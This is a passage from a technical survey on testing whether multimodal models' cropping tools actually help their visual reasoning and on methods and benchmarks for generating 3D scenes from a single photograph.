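Sorting the errors by type shows where tools help. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of intuitive visual reasoning, compares frontier models with and without an agent loop on 387 tasks and pools the results from four pairs. With the loop, failures in which the model misidentified an object, person or role fell from 181 to 147, and misjudgements of size, distance or fit fell from 137 to 105. But looking longer at a flat picture doesn't add depth information, and cases in which the model mistook an overlap in the picture for an alignment in space hardly changed, from 102 to 101.

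Taking more steps doesn't mean an agent is looking more carefully. With the model Opus 5, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, took a median of 81 steps on the tasks it got wrong and 67 on those it got right. With Fable 5.1, the medians were 65 and 54. Harder tasks probably account for some of the difference.

### Step three: change what the tool returns

A model can do better with a tool even if it doesn't use the tool's results. Writing the call may be enough to help, because the call has to specify what to look for and where. A tester can check for this by letting the model request a crop and then giving it something else.

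*The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on five tests of fine detail, replacing each crop a model requested with one of the same shape from a random place in the same picture. A random crop looks like a normal result, whereas a blank image might confuse the model just because it is unusual.

Replacing real crops with random ones affected the models very differently. On V*, a test of small details in large photographs, DeepEyes scored 83.3% with real crops and 83.8% with random ones, and Thyme went from 83.2% to 82.2%, so neither seems to have relied on what its crops showed. Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 91.1% to 30.4%, and Mini-o3 from 87.8% to 23.6%.

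Those two falls overstate how much the answers depend on the crops. The models often wrote in their reasoning that the returned picture didn't match the request, then called the tool again until they reached the call limit. This happened in 59% of Qwen3-VL-8B's runs and 85% of Mini-o3's. When the researchers forced a final answer at the limit, accuracy rose but stayed well below the normal score. A tester should therefore record how many runs reach the limit and require an answer from each.

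The researchers also examined single calls. They stopped the run before and after a call and read off the probabilities that the model gave to the answer options at that point. Their measure is the gap

g = P(correct option) − P(strongest wrong option)

and the visual evidence gain of a call is g after the real crop minus g after a random one. For DeepEyes, g rose by 0.41 on average after a real crop and by 0.36 after a random one. Nearly all of the rise came from making the call, and only 0.05 from what the crop showed. For Qwen3-VL-8B the rises were 0.20 and 0.00, so the whole effect came from the picture.

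They used these measurements to sort every run. In "calling without looking", the model was almost certain of the correct answer before its first call, or no crop made a difference. In "looking without planning", a crop helped, but the model kept calling after it was certain or used up its calls. They labelled the useful runs "calibrated". On V*, 73% of DeepEyes's runs were calling without looking and 8% were calibrated. The shares were 71% and 21% for Qwen3-VL-8B, and 35% and 45% for Mini-o3. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the calibrated runs added 7.6 points to accuracy and the others subtracted a little, for a net gain of 6.9 points.

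The word "illusion" is fair for DeepEyes but harsh for Qwen3-VL-8B, which answers 84% of the V* questions without any tool. Most of its runs therefore had no error to repair, and a needless crop in those runs takes extra time but doesn't reduce accuracy. Wang, Peng and colleagues suspect that rewarding only the final answer causes both failures, but they did not train models to test this, and they studied only cropping. The same approach would work for a text-reading tool, for instance by returning the text from a different region.

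The random-crop test works on a closed model if the tester controls the tool. Companies selling closed models usually don't give access to the probabilities, so the findings about single calls cover open models only.

### Whether the text of the call does the work

Shao and colleagues trained a model that never received a crop. With their method, TextCall, the model sees the original image and writes its reasoning and crop coordinates as usual, but the software returns only a short note that it skipped the image output. They trained two copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same 65,000 examples, one with real crops and one with TextCall. Across six tests, the TextCall version averaged 71.2% and the version with crops averaged 69.8%. The TextCall version took 2.9 seconds per question, and the version with crops took 4.1.

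They conclude that most of the benefit comes from the text of the call and that the returned pixels are largely redundant. Both parts of the text, the reasoning and the coordinates, mattered. In a smaller experiment with 9,500 examples, the model averaged 73.1% on three tests after training on both together, 66.3% with the reasoning alone and 61.8% with the coordinates alone.

Shao and colleagues' scores weaken the conclusion, however. The base model, answering directly with no tools and no further training, averages 73.9% on the same six tests, higher than either trained version's average. Neither version had learned to crop in a way that improved its answers, so the experiment can't show whether crops matter to a model that has. It also covers only one base model and one training run per version.

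The 1,000-question comparison from step one has a similar gap. Gemini-3-Flash scored 73.1% when it received the question and the text of the first tool call but no image, almost the same as with the image alone. But the model that wrote that text had seen the image, so its reasoning can describe what the image shows. With both the image and the text, the score rose to 79.4%, so each added something the other lacked.

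The two studies agree about models like DeepEyes. For Qwen3-VL-8B and Mini-o3, the random-crop results contradict any general claim that pixels don't matter. Shao and colleagues limit their claim to current training data and tests. They recommend that developers always report results for a version that keeps the tool call but withholds the image.

### What cropping adds on large pictures

Cropping should help most where shrinking the picture destroys the detail. HR-Bench tests this with pictures at 4K and 8K resolution. At 32 by 32 pixels per token, an 8K picture of 7,680 by 4,320 pixels would take up 32,400 tokens, so most systems shrink it. Wang, Peng and colleagues ran each model with and without its tool. The table gives the percentage correct without it, then with it.

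| Model | V* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3, 83.3 | 76.4, 75.0 | 72.6, 72.0 |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2, 84.8 | 74.4, 74.0 | 64.0, 68.2 |
| Thyme | 80.2, 83.2 | 74.7, 78.3 | 68.2, 73.0 |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3, 87.8 | 72.0, 76.8 | 67.4, 73.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0, 86.4 | 80.1, 80.1 | 76.9, 75.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2, 91.1 | 78.9, 83.9 | 75.7, 79.5 |

Three of the six models gain on all three tests, by between 3 and 7 points. Mini-o3 gains 21 points on VisualProbe, a harder search test. So cropping helps models that have learned where to crop. The comparison may slightly overstate the benefit, because a model trained to crop may answer less well when the instructions forbid it. Thyme gains from having the tool but loses almost nothing when the crops are random, so its gain may come from writing the code, as Shao and colleagues would predict.

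Small score differences on V* mean very little because the test has only 191 questions. One question is worth about half a point, and a score of 85% has a margin of error of about five points either way. Qwen3-VL-8B's gain of 6.9 points is about 13 questions. HR-Bench 4K has 800 questions, so its scores vary less by chance.

Scores from different laboratories don't match exactly either. Qwen3-VL-8B without tools gets 84.2% on V* from Wang, Peng and colleagues and 82.2% from Cui and colleagues. A fair ranking therefore needs a single laboratory's measurements, such as these from Wang, Shi and colleagues:

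| Model | V* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K | VisualProbe, hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (closed) | 89.0 | 90.8 | 86.4 | 40.6 |
| Beacon | 89.0 | 84.3 | 81.9 | 50.0 |
| Metis | 90.6 | 83.5 | 81.6 | 48.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.8 | 78.1 | 75.8 | 37.7 |

The open agents equal or beat Google's closed model on V* and the hard search questions, but they trail it by more than 4 points on HR-Bench. An agent's gain over its base model doesn't measure the value of the tool, because training also improves the answers a model gives without the tool. Cui and colleagues cite Ma and colleagues (2026), who attribute to the tool only 22 to 30% of the improvement that models make when they learn to crop by reinforcement learning.

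### Asking easy questions more than once

Testing a model once on each question gives an average score, which can hide how often the model fails at something simple. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a test built at Google to measure this. Its 544 questions come in groups of four closely related ones, and most people can answer them without special knowledge. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another is what colour the third letter of each word in a neon sign is.

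Each family started from a question that at least one of five models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, got wrong in four attempts in May or June 2026. The five best of 18 models now answer 96% to 98% correctly on one try.

When the test gives credit only for consistent success across repeated attempts and related questions, the five best models average 86%. Random errors alone would cause part of that drop, since a model that is right 97% of the time and makes errors at random gets four questions in a row right only 89% of the time. The weakest models drop far more, and across all 18 models the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranges from 8 to 80 points. The consistent score is more useful to someone who wants to automate a task.

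Errors in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with perception than with text. The 73% depends partly on how many of the questions involve pictures. The models answered without outside tools, so the exam measures what they see unaided.

*HumanSightBench* (2026) is a larger set of 2,876 short-answer questions, chosen because people find them easy, in seven categories from reading text to tracking objects. Models show consistent weaknesses on these questions too. A tester who needs a model to count parts on a tray or people in a queue should therefore test it on pictures of those things and repeat each question several times.

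## How one photograph becomes a 3D scene

To turn one photograph of a town square into a 3D scene, a model has to invent the parts of the square that the photograph doesn't show, which it wouldn't need to do to read a café's opening hours. Many different squares could have produced the same photograph, so the task has no unique answer.

### How much a photograph leaves out

Solid angle measures how much of the view around a point something takes up. The whole sphere around a camera is 4π steradians, or about 12.57. A picture that is a degrees wide and b degrees high covers

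solid angle = 4 arcsin(sin(a/2) × sin(b/2))

For a photograph 70 degrees wide and 50 degrees high, this gives

4 arcsin(sin 35° × sin 25°) = 4 arcsin(0.574 × 0.423) ≈ 0.98 steradians

A photograph that covers 0.98 of the sphere's 12.57 steradians shows about 8% of the sphere, so the generator has to invent the other 92%. A picture of 90 by 90 degrees covers exactly one sixth of the sphere, which is why several systems work with six square pictures arranged like the faces of a cube.

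Even a full panorama leaves out whatever is behind the visible objects, and a viewer who moves will uncover it. Suppose the edge of an object is d metres straight ahead and the wall behind it is D metres away. A sideways step of s metres uncovers a strip of wall with a width of

s × (D − d) / d

If a chair is 2 metres away and the wall behind it is 4 metres away, stepping 1 metre sideways uncovers 1 metre of wall. If the chair is only 1 metre away, the same step uncovers 3 metres.

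The quickest systems mostly avoid inventing what the photograph doesn't show. SHARP, an open-source model from Apple, converts one photograph into Gaussian splats in less than a second on most hardware, according to UploadVR's *Apple's Open-Source On-Device AI Instantly Turns Images Into Volumetric Scenes*. The result loses some detail, and the invented parts become more noticeable as the viewer moves away from the original viewpoint. A scene that people can walk through needs much more invented material, which developers produce in five main ways.

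### Painting a panorama first

*A Recipe for Generating 3D Worlds From a Single Image* (Schwarz, Rozumny and colleagues at Meta, 2025) divides the task into smaller problems that existing models could already handle. The method begins with a panorama, which settles what surrounds the viewer before any 3D work starts. An inpainting model, which fills in missing parts of pictures, paints the sky and the ground first. While it does so, the software keeps a copy of the photograph on the far side of the panorama, so that the model has something to match in both directions. The software then deletes the copy, and the model fills in the remaining parts one after another. A separate language model writes the instructions based on the photograph. It describes the setting in general terms, because if the photograph shows a man holding tulips, mentioning him could produce more such men around the viewer.

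Next, a depth estimator gives each pixel a distance in metres, which turns the panorama into a cloud of coloured points. Moving the camera exposes gaps behind objects, which the inpainting model also fills after a little extra training. The software then fits splats to the points and pictures. A person with a headset can explore the result within a 2-metre cube.

The cube is small because all the original material comes from one position. An error in depth moves a point along the line of sight from that position, so the scene still looks right from the centre. When the viewer steps away, the error makes objects look stretched or bent. Later systems start from the panorama and generate further views from other positions.

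### One2Scene step by step

*One2Scene* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds a rough 3D model, called a scaffold, from the panorama and uses it to guide a second generator. The process has five steps.

1. An existing image model turns the photograph into a panorama.
2. The software cuts the panorama into six flat pictures, the anchor views, one for each face of a cube. Flat pictures suit the next step because large datasets with known depths exist for ordinary photographs but not for panoramas. Each view is 95 degrees wide instead of 90, so it extends 2.5 degrees past each edge and shares a thin strip with its neighbours.
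3. A network estimates the depth of every pixel in all six views together, comparing the strips that they share.
4. The same network places one splat at each pixel's estimated position. This produces the scaffold in 0.5 seconds on an NVIDIA H20, a data-centre chip.
5. For each new camera pose, the software draws the scaffold from that pose, and a diffusion model turns the rough drawing into a finished picture.

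Wang and colleagues describe the third step as stereo matching. Ordinary stereo matching measures distance from how far an object shifts between two camera positions. The six anchor views share one position, so nothing shifts, and the depths remain estimates that the network learned to make. The overlap is there to make neighbouring views agree, so that a wall doesn't break where two pictures meet.

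The network starts from VGGT, a model that recovers geometry from photographs with plenty of overlap. To make up for the thin strips, Wang and colleagues added a step that combines the numerical features F₁ to F₆ of the six views:

Fᵢ′ = Fᵢ + E(H(C(F₁, …, F₆)))

C places the six sets of features on one panorama, H blends them across the seams, and E cuts the result back into six views. Adding these views to the original Fᵢ keeps the detail of each one. On Stanford2D3D, a set of indoor panoramas, the average depth error was 15.0% of the true distance for the original VGGT, 8.0% after training on panoramas, and 6.8% with the blending step as well, so most of the improvement came from the training. For a wall 4 metres away, 6.8% is still an error of about 27 centimetres.

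For a pixel at image position u with depth d, the centre of its splat is

μ = d · K⁻¹u + Δ

where K describes the lens and Δ is a small correction that the network predicts. Another part of the network predicts the splat's colour, shape and opacity. It also receives the original pixels, which preserve fine texture.

The fifth step combines two kinds of evidence. The anchor views are clean pictures but lack distance information, while the drawing of the scaffold has the right layout but has black holes where the panorama showed nothing. The developers therefore trained a separate small set of added weights for each kind of input. To make training examples, they reconstructed real scenes from a few video frames, which left similar holes, and paired each incomplete drawing with the real frame. When the generator makes many views, it also receives the earlier picture with the nearest camera pose,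 which helps keep invented areas consistent between views.

Wang and colleagues tested the system on 40 scenes, half indoors and half outdoors. They estimated the camera pose from the generated pictures and compared it with the pose they requested. The table gives the average error in direction, a combined error for direction and position, and a score for how closely the pictures match the photograph in content and style. SEVA and VMem are earlier generators that produce views from given camera poses. The last two rows show altered versions of One2Scene.

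| System | Direction error (degrees) | Combined pose error | Match with the photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| VMem | 32.6 | 0.998 | 75.8 |
| SEVA | 9.5 | 0.558 | 87.8 |
| SEVA with the six anchor views | 6.6 | 0.460 | 88.7 |
| One2Scene | 6.1 | 0.389 | 90.0 |
| One2Scene with a scaffold from another model | 21.0 | 0.616 | 82.0 |
| One2Scene without separate weights for the two inputs | 14.9 | 0.655 | 85.3 |

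Both altered versions have a larger pose error than SEVA with the anchor views and no scaffold. A scaffold therefore helps only if its geometry is good and the generator has learned to use it. The pose scores may also favour One2Scene, because the researchers estimated the poses with VGGT, the model they built the scaffold network from.

One2Scene generates each final view as a picture, so two views can still differ in small ways. Wang and colleagues suggest fitting a new 3D scene to the finished pictures to remove the differences.

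### Moving a panoramic camera through the scene

*ABot-3DWorld 0* (Sun, Tang and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese map service AMAP, includes that final fitting stage. It also starts with a panorama and estimated depths, then generates a video from a virtual 360-degree camera that moves through the scene.

The software first works out where the camera can go. It converts the estimated depths into a rough mesh and uses a navigation tool from video games to find the walkable areas. Qwen3-VL-8B picks out objects worth approaching. A planner then chooses paths that avoid collisions, cover the walkable area, pass close to these objects and give enough overlap for reconstruction.

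A video generator with 14 billion weights produces the panoramic video. For each frame, it receives an image of the point cloud as seen from the new position, a depth map, and a mask marking the pixels that the point cloud covers. The generator can correct the marked pixels and must fill in the others. It also receives up to four earlier panoramas from nearby positions.

One panoramic frame covers the whole sphere, which would take at least 13 ordinary frames of 70 by 50 degrees, but each part of the view gets few pixels. An image model therefore sharpens views of the first splat scene, and the software refits the splats twice. Panoramas also have a seam, because the left and right edges of the flat picture meet in the real view. Before encoding the picture, the software copies an eighth of its width from each edge to the opposite side, and it crops the copies afterwards.

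Sun and colleagues then trained the video generator further by reinforcement learning. They based the reward on following pixels from one frame to a later one and back, since in a consistent scene each pixel should return to where it started. A video in which almost nothing moves would also pass this test, so they added a second reward that falls as the video departs from what the generator produced before this training. The gains were small. When they fitted splats to videos of 100 scenes, the match between the splats and the video rose from 34.1 to 35.3 decibels.

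On a computer with four consumer graphics cards, video generation takes about 12 minutes and reconstruction about 10. Given several photographs or a video, the software reconstructs the real place and fills in only what is missing, but from a single photograph it generates what its developers call a "creative world". A shop owner who wants customers to see the real shop should therefore supply more than one picture.

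### Filming first and reconstructing afterwards

A panorama shows only what is visible from one point, which makes it a poor start for a long street or a house with many rooms. NVIDIA's Lyra 2.0 instead uses a video generator to extend the photograph along a camera path, in segments of 80 frames. The user draws the path and can add text about what should come into view. A second network then converts the video into splats.

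The typical fault is that the generator produces a different room when the camera leaves a room and comes back much later. This happens because the generator can take only a limited number of earlier frames as its condition, and the frames that showed the room are no longer among them. *Lyra 2.0* (Shen, Bahmani and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by storing every frame with its camera pose and estimated depth. Before each new segment, the software projects the stored points into the new view and selects the five frames that together cover most of it. The generator receives these frames and a map that links their pixels to positions in the new view.

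The map contains positions but no colours. Moving the old pixels to their new places would leave holes and stretched areas, which generators tend to copy. In tests by Shen and colleagues, GEN3C, an earlier NVIDIA system that does supply moved pixels, followed the camera path more accurately than Lyra 2.0 but produced worse pictures.

Lyra 2.0 keeps the points from each frame separate. Merging them into a single point cloud lowered its score for following the camera path from 63.9 to 49.9, because errors in the estimated depths built up. One2Scene does benefit from a single 3D model. Its scaffold is finished before the generator makes any new views, so a bad view can't damage it, but the scaffold covers only what the panorama shows. Lyra 2.0 has to estimate new geometry from its own output as the camera moves on, so errors can carry forward, and it needs extra training against drift.

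Frames that look consistent to a viewer can still have small inconsistencies that leave stray splats floating in the air. Shen and colleagues reduced this problem by training the reconstruction network on generated videos, so that it tolerates small inconsistencies. They also made a faster generator that uses 4 denoising steps instead of 35 and takes about a thirteenth of the time. The system handles only static scenes, so it can't add people walking across the square.

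### One model with a spatial context

The systems described so far pass results between separate models for pictures, depth and splats. Atlas, which World Labs announced on 1 September 2026, generates the pictures and depth maps with one model. Rubloff notes in *World Labs Announces New World Model, Atlas* that the company's previous model, RTFM, generated each frame from earlier ones without any explicit geometry.

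Every picture and depth map that goes into Atlas has a camera pose attached. World Labs calls the collection a spatial context, because each item has a position in space as well as in the sequence. The user supplies one or more pictures and a camera path, and the model generates each new view from everything in the context. The user can place two unrelated photographs at different positions, and the model generates a doorway or hallway to connect them.

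Atlas makes a 3D scene from one photograph by generating new views and their depths together. The depths give a point cloud, and the model fills the remaining gaps and converts the cloud into splats. Generating views and depths together should reduce mismatches between appearance and geometry, although World Labs hasn't published a test of this.

In one of World Labs' examples, Atlas generated an aerial view from a single ground-level photograph of a garden. The garden was accurate, but everything around it was invented. Adding a photograph of the cottage next to the garden made the cottage accurate too, but the house to the left was still invented. Adding a third photograph, of that house, made the entire scene accurate. Atlas's context can hold more than a hundred pictures, and the company considers two or three enough for a faithful result in most cases.

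The company's test results don't measure how well Atlas works from one photograph. Atlas's reconstruction error averages 2.5%, but in that test it received a set of pictures with known camera poses. The camera-control test did use single photographs, and human raters preferred Atlas to five video generators in 75 to 94% of comparisons. However, Atlas had an advantage because the generators received the camera path only as a written description. Rubloff points out that all the figures come from the company and that World Labs published no paper, model card or code with the announcement.

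At first, only selected partners had access to the model. World Labs released it on 12 November, with tools and an interface for developers, a week after presenting a real-time version.

### Rebuilding the scene object by object

In a scene made of one cloud of splats, a viewer can walk around a chair but can't pick it up, because nothing separates the chair from the floor. Shan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Unravel*, turn a photograph of a room into separate objects. Their software first empties the room in the picture, layer by layer:

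1. GPT-5.5, a model from OpenAI, lists the objects that nothing else covers and marks the rest for protection. The contents of a container go before the container.
2. An image editor removes the listed objects and paints in what they were hiding.
3. GPT-5.5 checks the edited picture for missed objects, accidental removals and invented additions. The software uses the edit only if it passes.
4. Before an object disappears, another model outlines it. The image editor redraws it as a clean picture, and an image-to-3D model converts that picture into a mesh.
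5. A depth estimator produces 3D points for the edited picture. The software aligns them with the points from the original photograph, using only pixels that no edit has touched, and adds the newly uncovered surfaces.

Once the room is empty, the software puts the objects back in reverse order, so that the table is in place before the cup. It fits each mesh to the 3D points that belong to the object. Because a photograph may show only the front of a cupboard, the mesh can be deeper than the visible points but not shallower. The software then moves floating objects down to a surface and separates objects that overlap. Finally, GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, checks pictures of the finished scene for misplaced objects.

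Shan and colleagues compared this with making meshes directly from the original photograph, using 160 objects in five scenes. On a scale from 1 to 10, 15 people gave the Unravel meshes an average of 8.6 and the direct ones 4.9. Removing the objects in front can't explain the whole gain. Only about a third of the objects were extracted in rounds after the first, and if they alone had improved, they would have had to gain about 11 points on average, which is more than the scale allows. Some of the gain probably comes from the clean redrawing in step 4.

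The raters compared each mesh with the picture from the round in which the object was easiest to see. If the object was partly hidden at first, that picture can include parts that the image editor generated. The scores therefore measure how well the meshes match the edited pictures rather than the real room.

The method is also most likely to fail during image editing. In a crowded room, each edit may slightly change or move the objects that remain. These changes can accumulate over the four to eight rounds that a scene takes, until the points no longer line up and objects end up in the wrong place.

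### Agents that build scenes with code

An agent can also build the scene by writing code or operating 3D software, checking and correcting its work as it goes, as VIGA and SceneAssistant do. The result is easy to edit because each object is a separate item in the program, so changing a chair's coordinates moves the chair. The typical fault is imprecise placement, because the model has to judge sizes and positions from a flat picture.

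Shan and colleagues tried two versions of this with GPT-6 Astra at its "Ultra" setting. In the first, Astra made both the meshes and the layout from the photograph. It got the general arrangement right, but its meshes were coarser than those of a dedicated image-to-3D model. In the second, Astra received the finished meshes from Unravel and the outline of each object in the picture, and only had to choose sizes and poses. It still misplaced some objects, and the meshes can't explain those errors. However, the evidence consists of example pictures chosen by the developers of a competing method, who didn't score the layouts.

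World Labs offers Atlas through a developer interface and connects it to Blender, a free 3D program. An agent could therefore use a scene generator for the surroundings and write code only for the objects that have to move.

### When splats are enough and when a scene needs a mesh

Splats are enough if the scene only needs to be looked at, as in a virtual tour or a film background. They are also becoming easier to use. Blender 5.3 can import them without an add-on, according to the news site that Rubloff edits.

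If a game character or a simulated robot has to touch the scene, the splats need a collision mesh. The mesh can be plain, because nobody sees it, but it has to match the splats. Where it doesn't, a character may walk through a visible table or bump into empty air.

ABot-3DWorld 0 makes its collision mesh by dividing the space into small cells and adding up the density of the splats in each. It treats dense cells as solid and extracts a closed surface around them. It keeps only the largest connected pieces, which removes many stray splats, and then simplifies and smooths the surface. This process can damage thin objects such as chair legs and railings. The software also adds six invisible walls around the scene to keep visitors inside.

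Lyra 2.0 instead calculates the depth of the splats from each camera position, combines the results into a map of the distance to the nearest surface, and places the mesh where that distance is zero. It uses fine cells near the camera path and coarse ones far away, so a robot that strays far from the path will encounter cruder geometry. Shen and colleagues loaded scenes made this way into Isaac Sim, NVIDIA's robot simulator, and had robots move through them.

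| System | What it produces | What a user can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| One2Scene | Pictures from any requested pose, guided by a splat scaffold | Look around |
| ABot-3DWorld 0 | Splats and a collision mesh | Look and walk around |
| Lyra 2.0 | Splats and a mesh | Look around, run a robot through the scene |
| Atlas | Pictures, video, point clouds and splats, with a separate tool that converts splats to meshes | Look around, or use the mesh in a game |
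| Unravel | A separate mesh for each object, with floor and walls | Move, replace and rearrange objects |

A single mesh of the whole scene is enough to simulate walking and driving, but simulating a robot that picks up a cup requires a separate mesh for the cup, as in Unravel. The simulator also needs values for the cup's weight and slipperiness, which a photograph doesn't record, so someone has to measure or estimate them.

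## How to judge a generated 3D scene

A generated scene combines surfaces that a camera recorded with surfaces that a model made up. A tester has to separate the two before judging the scene, because a made-up surface that differs from the real one isn't evidence of a bad generator.

### Seen, inferred and invented

A part of a scene is seen if an input photograph shows it. It is inferred if the photographs don't show it but narrow down what it can be, and invented if they don't. In demonstrations by World Labs, Atlas generated the back of a robot, which is inference, and a lawn next to a pool, which is closer to invention. A wall in a photograph is seen, but its distance from the camera has to be inferred.

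More photographs change parts of the scene from invented to seen. In World Labs' cottage example, the cottage and the main house each changed once Atlas received a photograph of it.

A tester can score all the parts of a scene that are visible in the input by comparing them with reality. The tester can score inferred parts the same way with another photograph or a measurement, although a guess that is slightly wrong may still be reasonable. The tester can't score invented parts this way unless the user asked for a copy of a real place. Otherwise, the tester can only check whether the invented parts stay the same when the camera returns and whether they are physically possible.

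*WorldForge V2* shows how to keep the groups apart in the scores. The software marks which pixels of a new view show surfaces from the original photograph. If M is 1 for those pixels and 0 for the rest, and D is the error at each pixel, then

error on observed parts = Σ M·D / Σ M

error on newly exposed parts = Σ (1 − M)·D / Σ (1 − M)

Suppose the photograph covers 30% of a new view. One generator has an error of 0.2 in that part and 0.7 in the rest, which averages 0.55. A second generator damages the photographed part, with an error of 0.4, but happens to guess the rest better, with an error of 0.6. Its average is 0.54, so a single score would rank it slightly higher.

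### Similarity to held-out photographs

The usual test uses real photographs of the place that the tester keeps from the generator. The software draws the scene from the same camera pose and compares the two pictures. PSNR compares them pixel by pixel. With brightness running from 0 to 1, and MSE the average squared difference,

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(1 / MSE)

SSIM compares the local structure of two pictures, and a higher score is better. LPIPS compares the features that a neural network detects in each picture, which comes closer to how people judge similarity.

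All three measures penalise invented content. *ArgsWorld* (2026) compares six systems that each generated eight views of real scenes from one photograph. The best PSNR was 11.6 decibels, which corresponds to a typical pixel error of about 26% of the range from black to white. In many photographs, a blank picture in the average colour would score about as well. A score this low mostly reflects how much of each view the photograph does not determine.

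PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS can also miss errors in a generated view. *Appreciate the View* (2025) compared valid new views with incorrect versions made with an inpainting model. The three measures failed to separate them and sometimes gave the incorrect versions better scores, because both kinds looked much like the real photograph.

*ESC* (2026) added objects to scenes whose geometry stayed consistent. Image similarity fell sharply in the views that showed the new objects, but a measure of 3D agreement still indicated that the scene was consistent. Testers therefore need to check geometry separately from image similarity.

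### Depth and the camera path

Depth error is the average difference between generated and real distances, as a share of the real distance. Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Orbia*, a benchmark of 3D consistency, first multiply all the generated depths D̂ by one number a, the median of D / D̂, because a photograph doesn't fix the overall size of a scene:

depth error = average of |a·D̂ − D| / D

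If three walls are 2, 4 and 8 metres away and the generator puts them at 1, 2 and 4 metres, the scale factor a is 2 and the error is zero, because the shape is right even though the room is half its real size. A tester who needs real dimensions should therefore also measure one known length in the scene, such as the height of a door. If the generator puts the third wall at 5 metres instead of 4, that wall's error is 25% and the average is about 8%.

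The next measure is the gap between the camera path the user requested and the path the generator delivered. Software estimates the delivered path from the generated frames. Duan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *WorldScore*, combine the error in direction and the error in position:

camera error = √(direction error × position error)

With this formula, a camera that turns exactly as requested but moves to the wrong place still gets a product close to zero, because its direction error is close to zero. Lu and colleagues avoid this by scoring direction and position separately. Both methods adjust for overall scale, so a camera that moves half as far as requested along a path of the right shape loses no points.

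Lu and colleagues also check whether the camera moves in the requested direction at each moment. LingBot-World v2 scored 79 out of 100 on direction but 51 on position, so its camera often moved the right way but for the wrong distance or at the wrong time.

If the frames contradict one another, no single path fits them all, and the software returns a poor estimate of the path.

### Leaving and coming back

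In a revisit test, the camera moves away and then returns. The tester compares the later view with the photograph for parts the photograph shows, and with the first generated version for parts the model invented.

A comparison of first and later visits to a place has to include fine detail as well as general content. In Orbia, the video generator MiniMax H3 scored 77 for overall resemblance between visits, but only 17 for perceptual similarity from the same camera position. When the camera returned, it showed the same kind of scene with different textures and objects.

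This test matters for systems that generate each view as the camera moves. A finished splat scene passes it automatically because its splats stay in place.

### Physics

Two direct measures of physical plausibility are how deeply objects cut into each other and how far they hover above whatever should support them. *φ-Scene* (2026), which rebuilds scenes from images, also releases the objects in a physics simulator and records how far each one moves and turns. It repeats this test in a second simulator because its method uses the first to settle the objects, which could have made its results look better.

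Releasing everything at once can produce chaos, since overlapping objects push each other away. Lee, Baik and colleagues (2026), in *SimuScene*, therefore test one object at a time, starting with the lowest:

1. The software moves the object out of anything it overlaps.
2. It lets the object fall and stops it at first contact.
3. It adds up the vertical movement from both steps, taking direction into account, and divides the total by the object's height.

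Lee and colleagues score a floating object by dividing the gap beneath it by the object's height. A mug 10 centimetres tall that hovers 1 centimetre above a table scores 0.1, and a book 3 centimetres thick with the same gap scores 0.33. If the score is below 0.15, they stretch the object to close the gap. Otherwise, they generate its shape again, because the photograph probably hid part of the object and the model completed it badly. Stretching makes the scene stable but can also hide an error in the object's position.

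The drop test doesn't detect a wrong overall scale, because everything in a room twice its proper size still rests on something. But a vase falling from what should be an 80-centimetre table would take nearly 0.6 seconds to land instead of 0.4, and a robot arm of normal length might not reach the tabletop.

Objects that rest correctly may still not work. *ScIntBench* (Ying, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested rooms that 12 systems had generated from text, using a simulated robot arm and a pressure probe for 203 tasks, such as pushing a table or opening a fridge. Scenes from one system, SAGE, had almost no collisions and 98% passed the stability check, but only 12% of the tasks succeeded. No task succeeded in scenes from seven of the systems. The highest success rate was 37%, in scenes from Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code.

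The most common problem was that the object was absent or lacked something the task needed, such as a hinge. This stopped 1,534 of the 2,436 combinations of system and task from running. Existing simulation scenes passed all ten matching tasks, so the tasks were possible. The systems started from text, but a scene made from a photograph can also lack hinges, because neither text nor a photograph supplies a working mechanism.

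### An independent benchmark

WorldScore was an early attempt to compare 3D scene generators and video generators on the same tasks. Duan and colleagues assembled 3,000 examples and tested 19 models on ten measures. Each example has a picture, a description of what should come next and a camera instruction. Every system had to produce a video so that the same measures could be applied to all of them.

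To measure 3D consistency, the software estimates the depth of every pixel and checks whether neighbouring frames agree. Because it compares only neighbouring frames, a room can pass even if it changes gradually or is different when the camera returns.

Orbia covers both cases. Lu and colleagues tested 27 models, of which 19 take camera paths or movement commands and eight take a starting picture and text. Most of the researchers are at universities, but one partner is LightSpeed, a games studio owned by Tencent. Tencent also makes some of the tested models, including HunyuanVideo1.5. This is a possible conflict of interest, although no Tencent model came near the top overall.

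The benchmark has 480 short cases of about 22 seconds, 300 from real footage and 180 from simulated scenes. Half of them also have a one-minute version with three revisits instead of one. Each model receives a starting picture, a description and one of six kinds of camera path, such as moving sideways and back, circling an object or looking twice into a hidden area. The testers withhold a second view of the same place, with its depth. They use software to estimate the camera path and depth from the generated video, then calculate three scores for consistency:

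- **Input kept.** The return to the start counts for 30%, the match with the withheld view for 40%, and whether landmarks keep their identity for 30%. The withheld view counts only where the starting picture showed the same surface. Landmarks also get their own scores in the first two comparisons, because they typically fill about 5% of the picture and a missing lamp would hardly change the average.
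- **Invented content kept.** Half the score comes from comparing the first and later visits directly, and half from matching their surfaces in 3D.
- **3D self-consistency.** Three parts test whether views agree on depth, features and relative scale. For the fourth, the software builds splats from 64 frames and tries to reproduce 16 others.

The table shows some of the results, on a scale from 0 to 100. The last three models received the camera path as text.

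| Model | Camera control | Visual quality | Input kept | Invented content kept | 3D self-consistency | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWM-H3 | 79.9 | 74.8 | 69.3 | 70.3 | 68.8 | 76.3 |
| Lyra 2.0 | 81.6 | 71.4 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 61.5 | 74.8 |
| GEN3C | 75.5 | 67.6 | 75.2 | 68.6 | 60.2 | 72.0 |
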